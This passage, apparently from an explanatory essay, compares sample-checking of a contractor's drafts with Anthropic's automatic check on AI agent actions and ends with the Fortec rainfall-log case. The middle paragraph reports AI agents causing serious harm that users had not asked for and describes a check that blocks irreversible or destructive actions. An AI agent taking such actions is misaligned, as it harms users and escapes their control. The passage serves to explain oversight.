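At a 5 percent error rate, the important drafts contain about one error a week, and the reviewer has a good chance of finding it. The other drafts contain about nine errors, and at least eight get through. The contractor ends up with more errors than before but fewer serious ones, which is a sensible trade if somebody can easily correct the less serious ones later.

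Anthropic's automatic check similarly lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. In sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with the automatic check (2.4 percent) than with manual approval (6.3 percent). Users chose which kind of review to use, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Software-enforced limits on an agent's access are useful with either kind of review.

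It is difficult to decide which project records are low-risk, because an entry that affects almost nothing on the day can matter later. In the Fortec case, the contractor's claim for extra time depended on rainfall figures in daily logs, which a contractor would naturally put among the drafts that get only a sample check. Ordinary software could compare every rainfall entry with the weather station's data, leaving the reviewer more time for entries that only a person can check.
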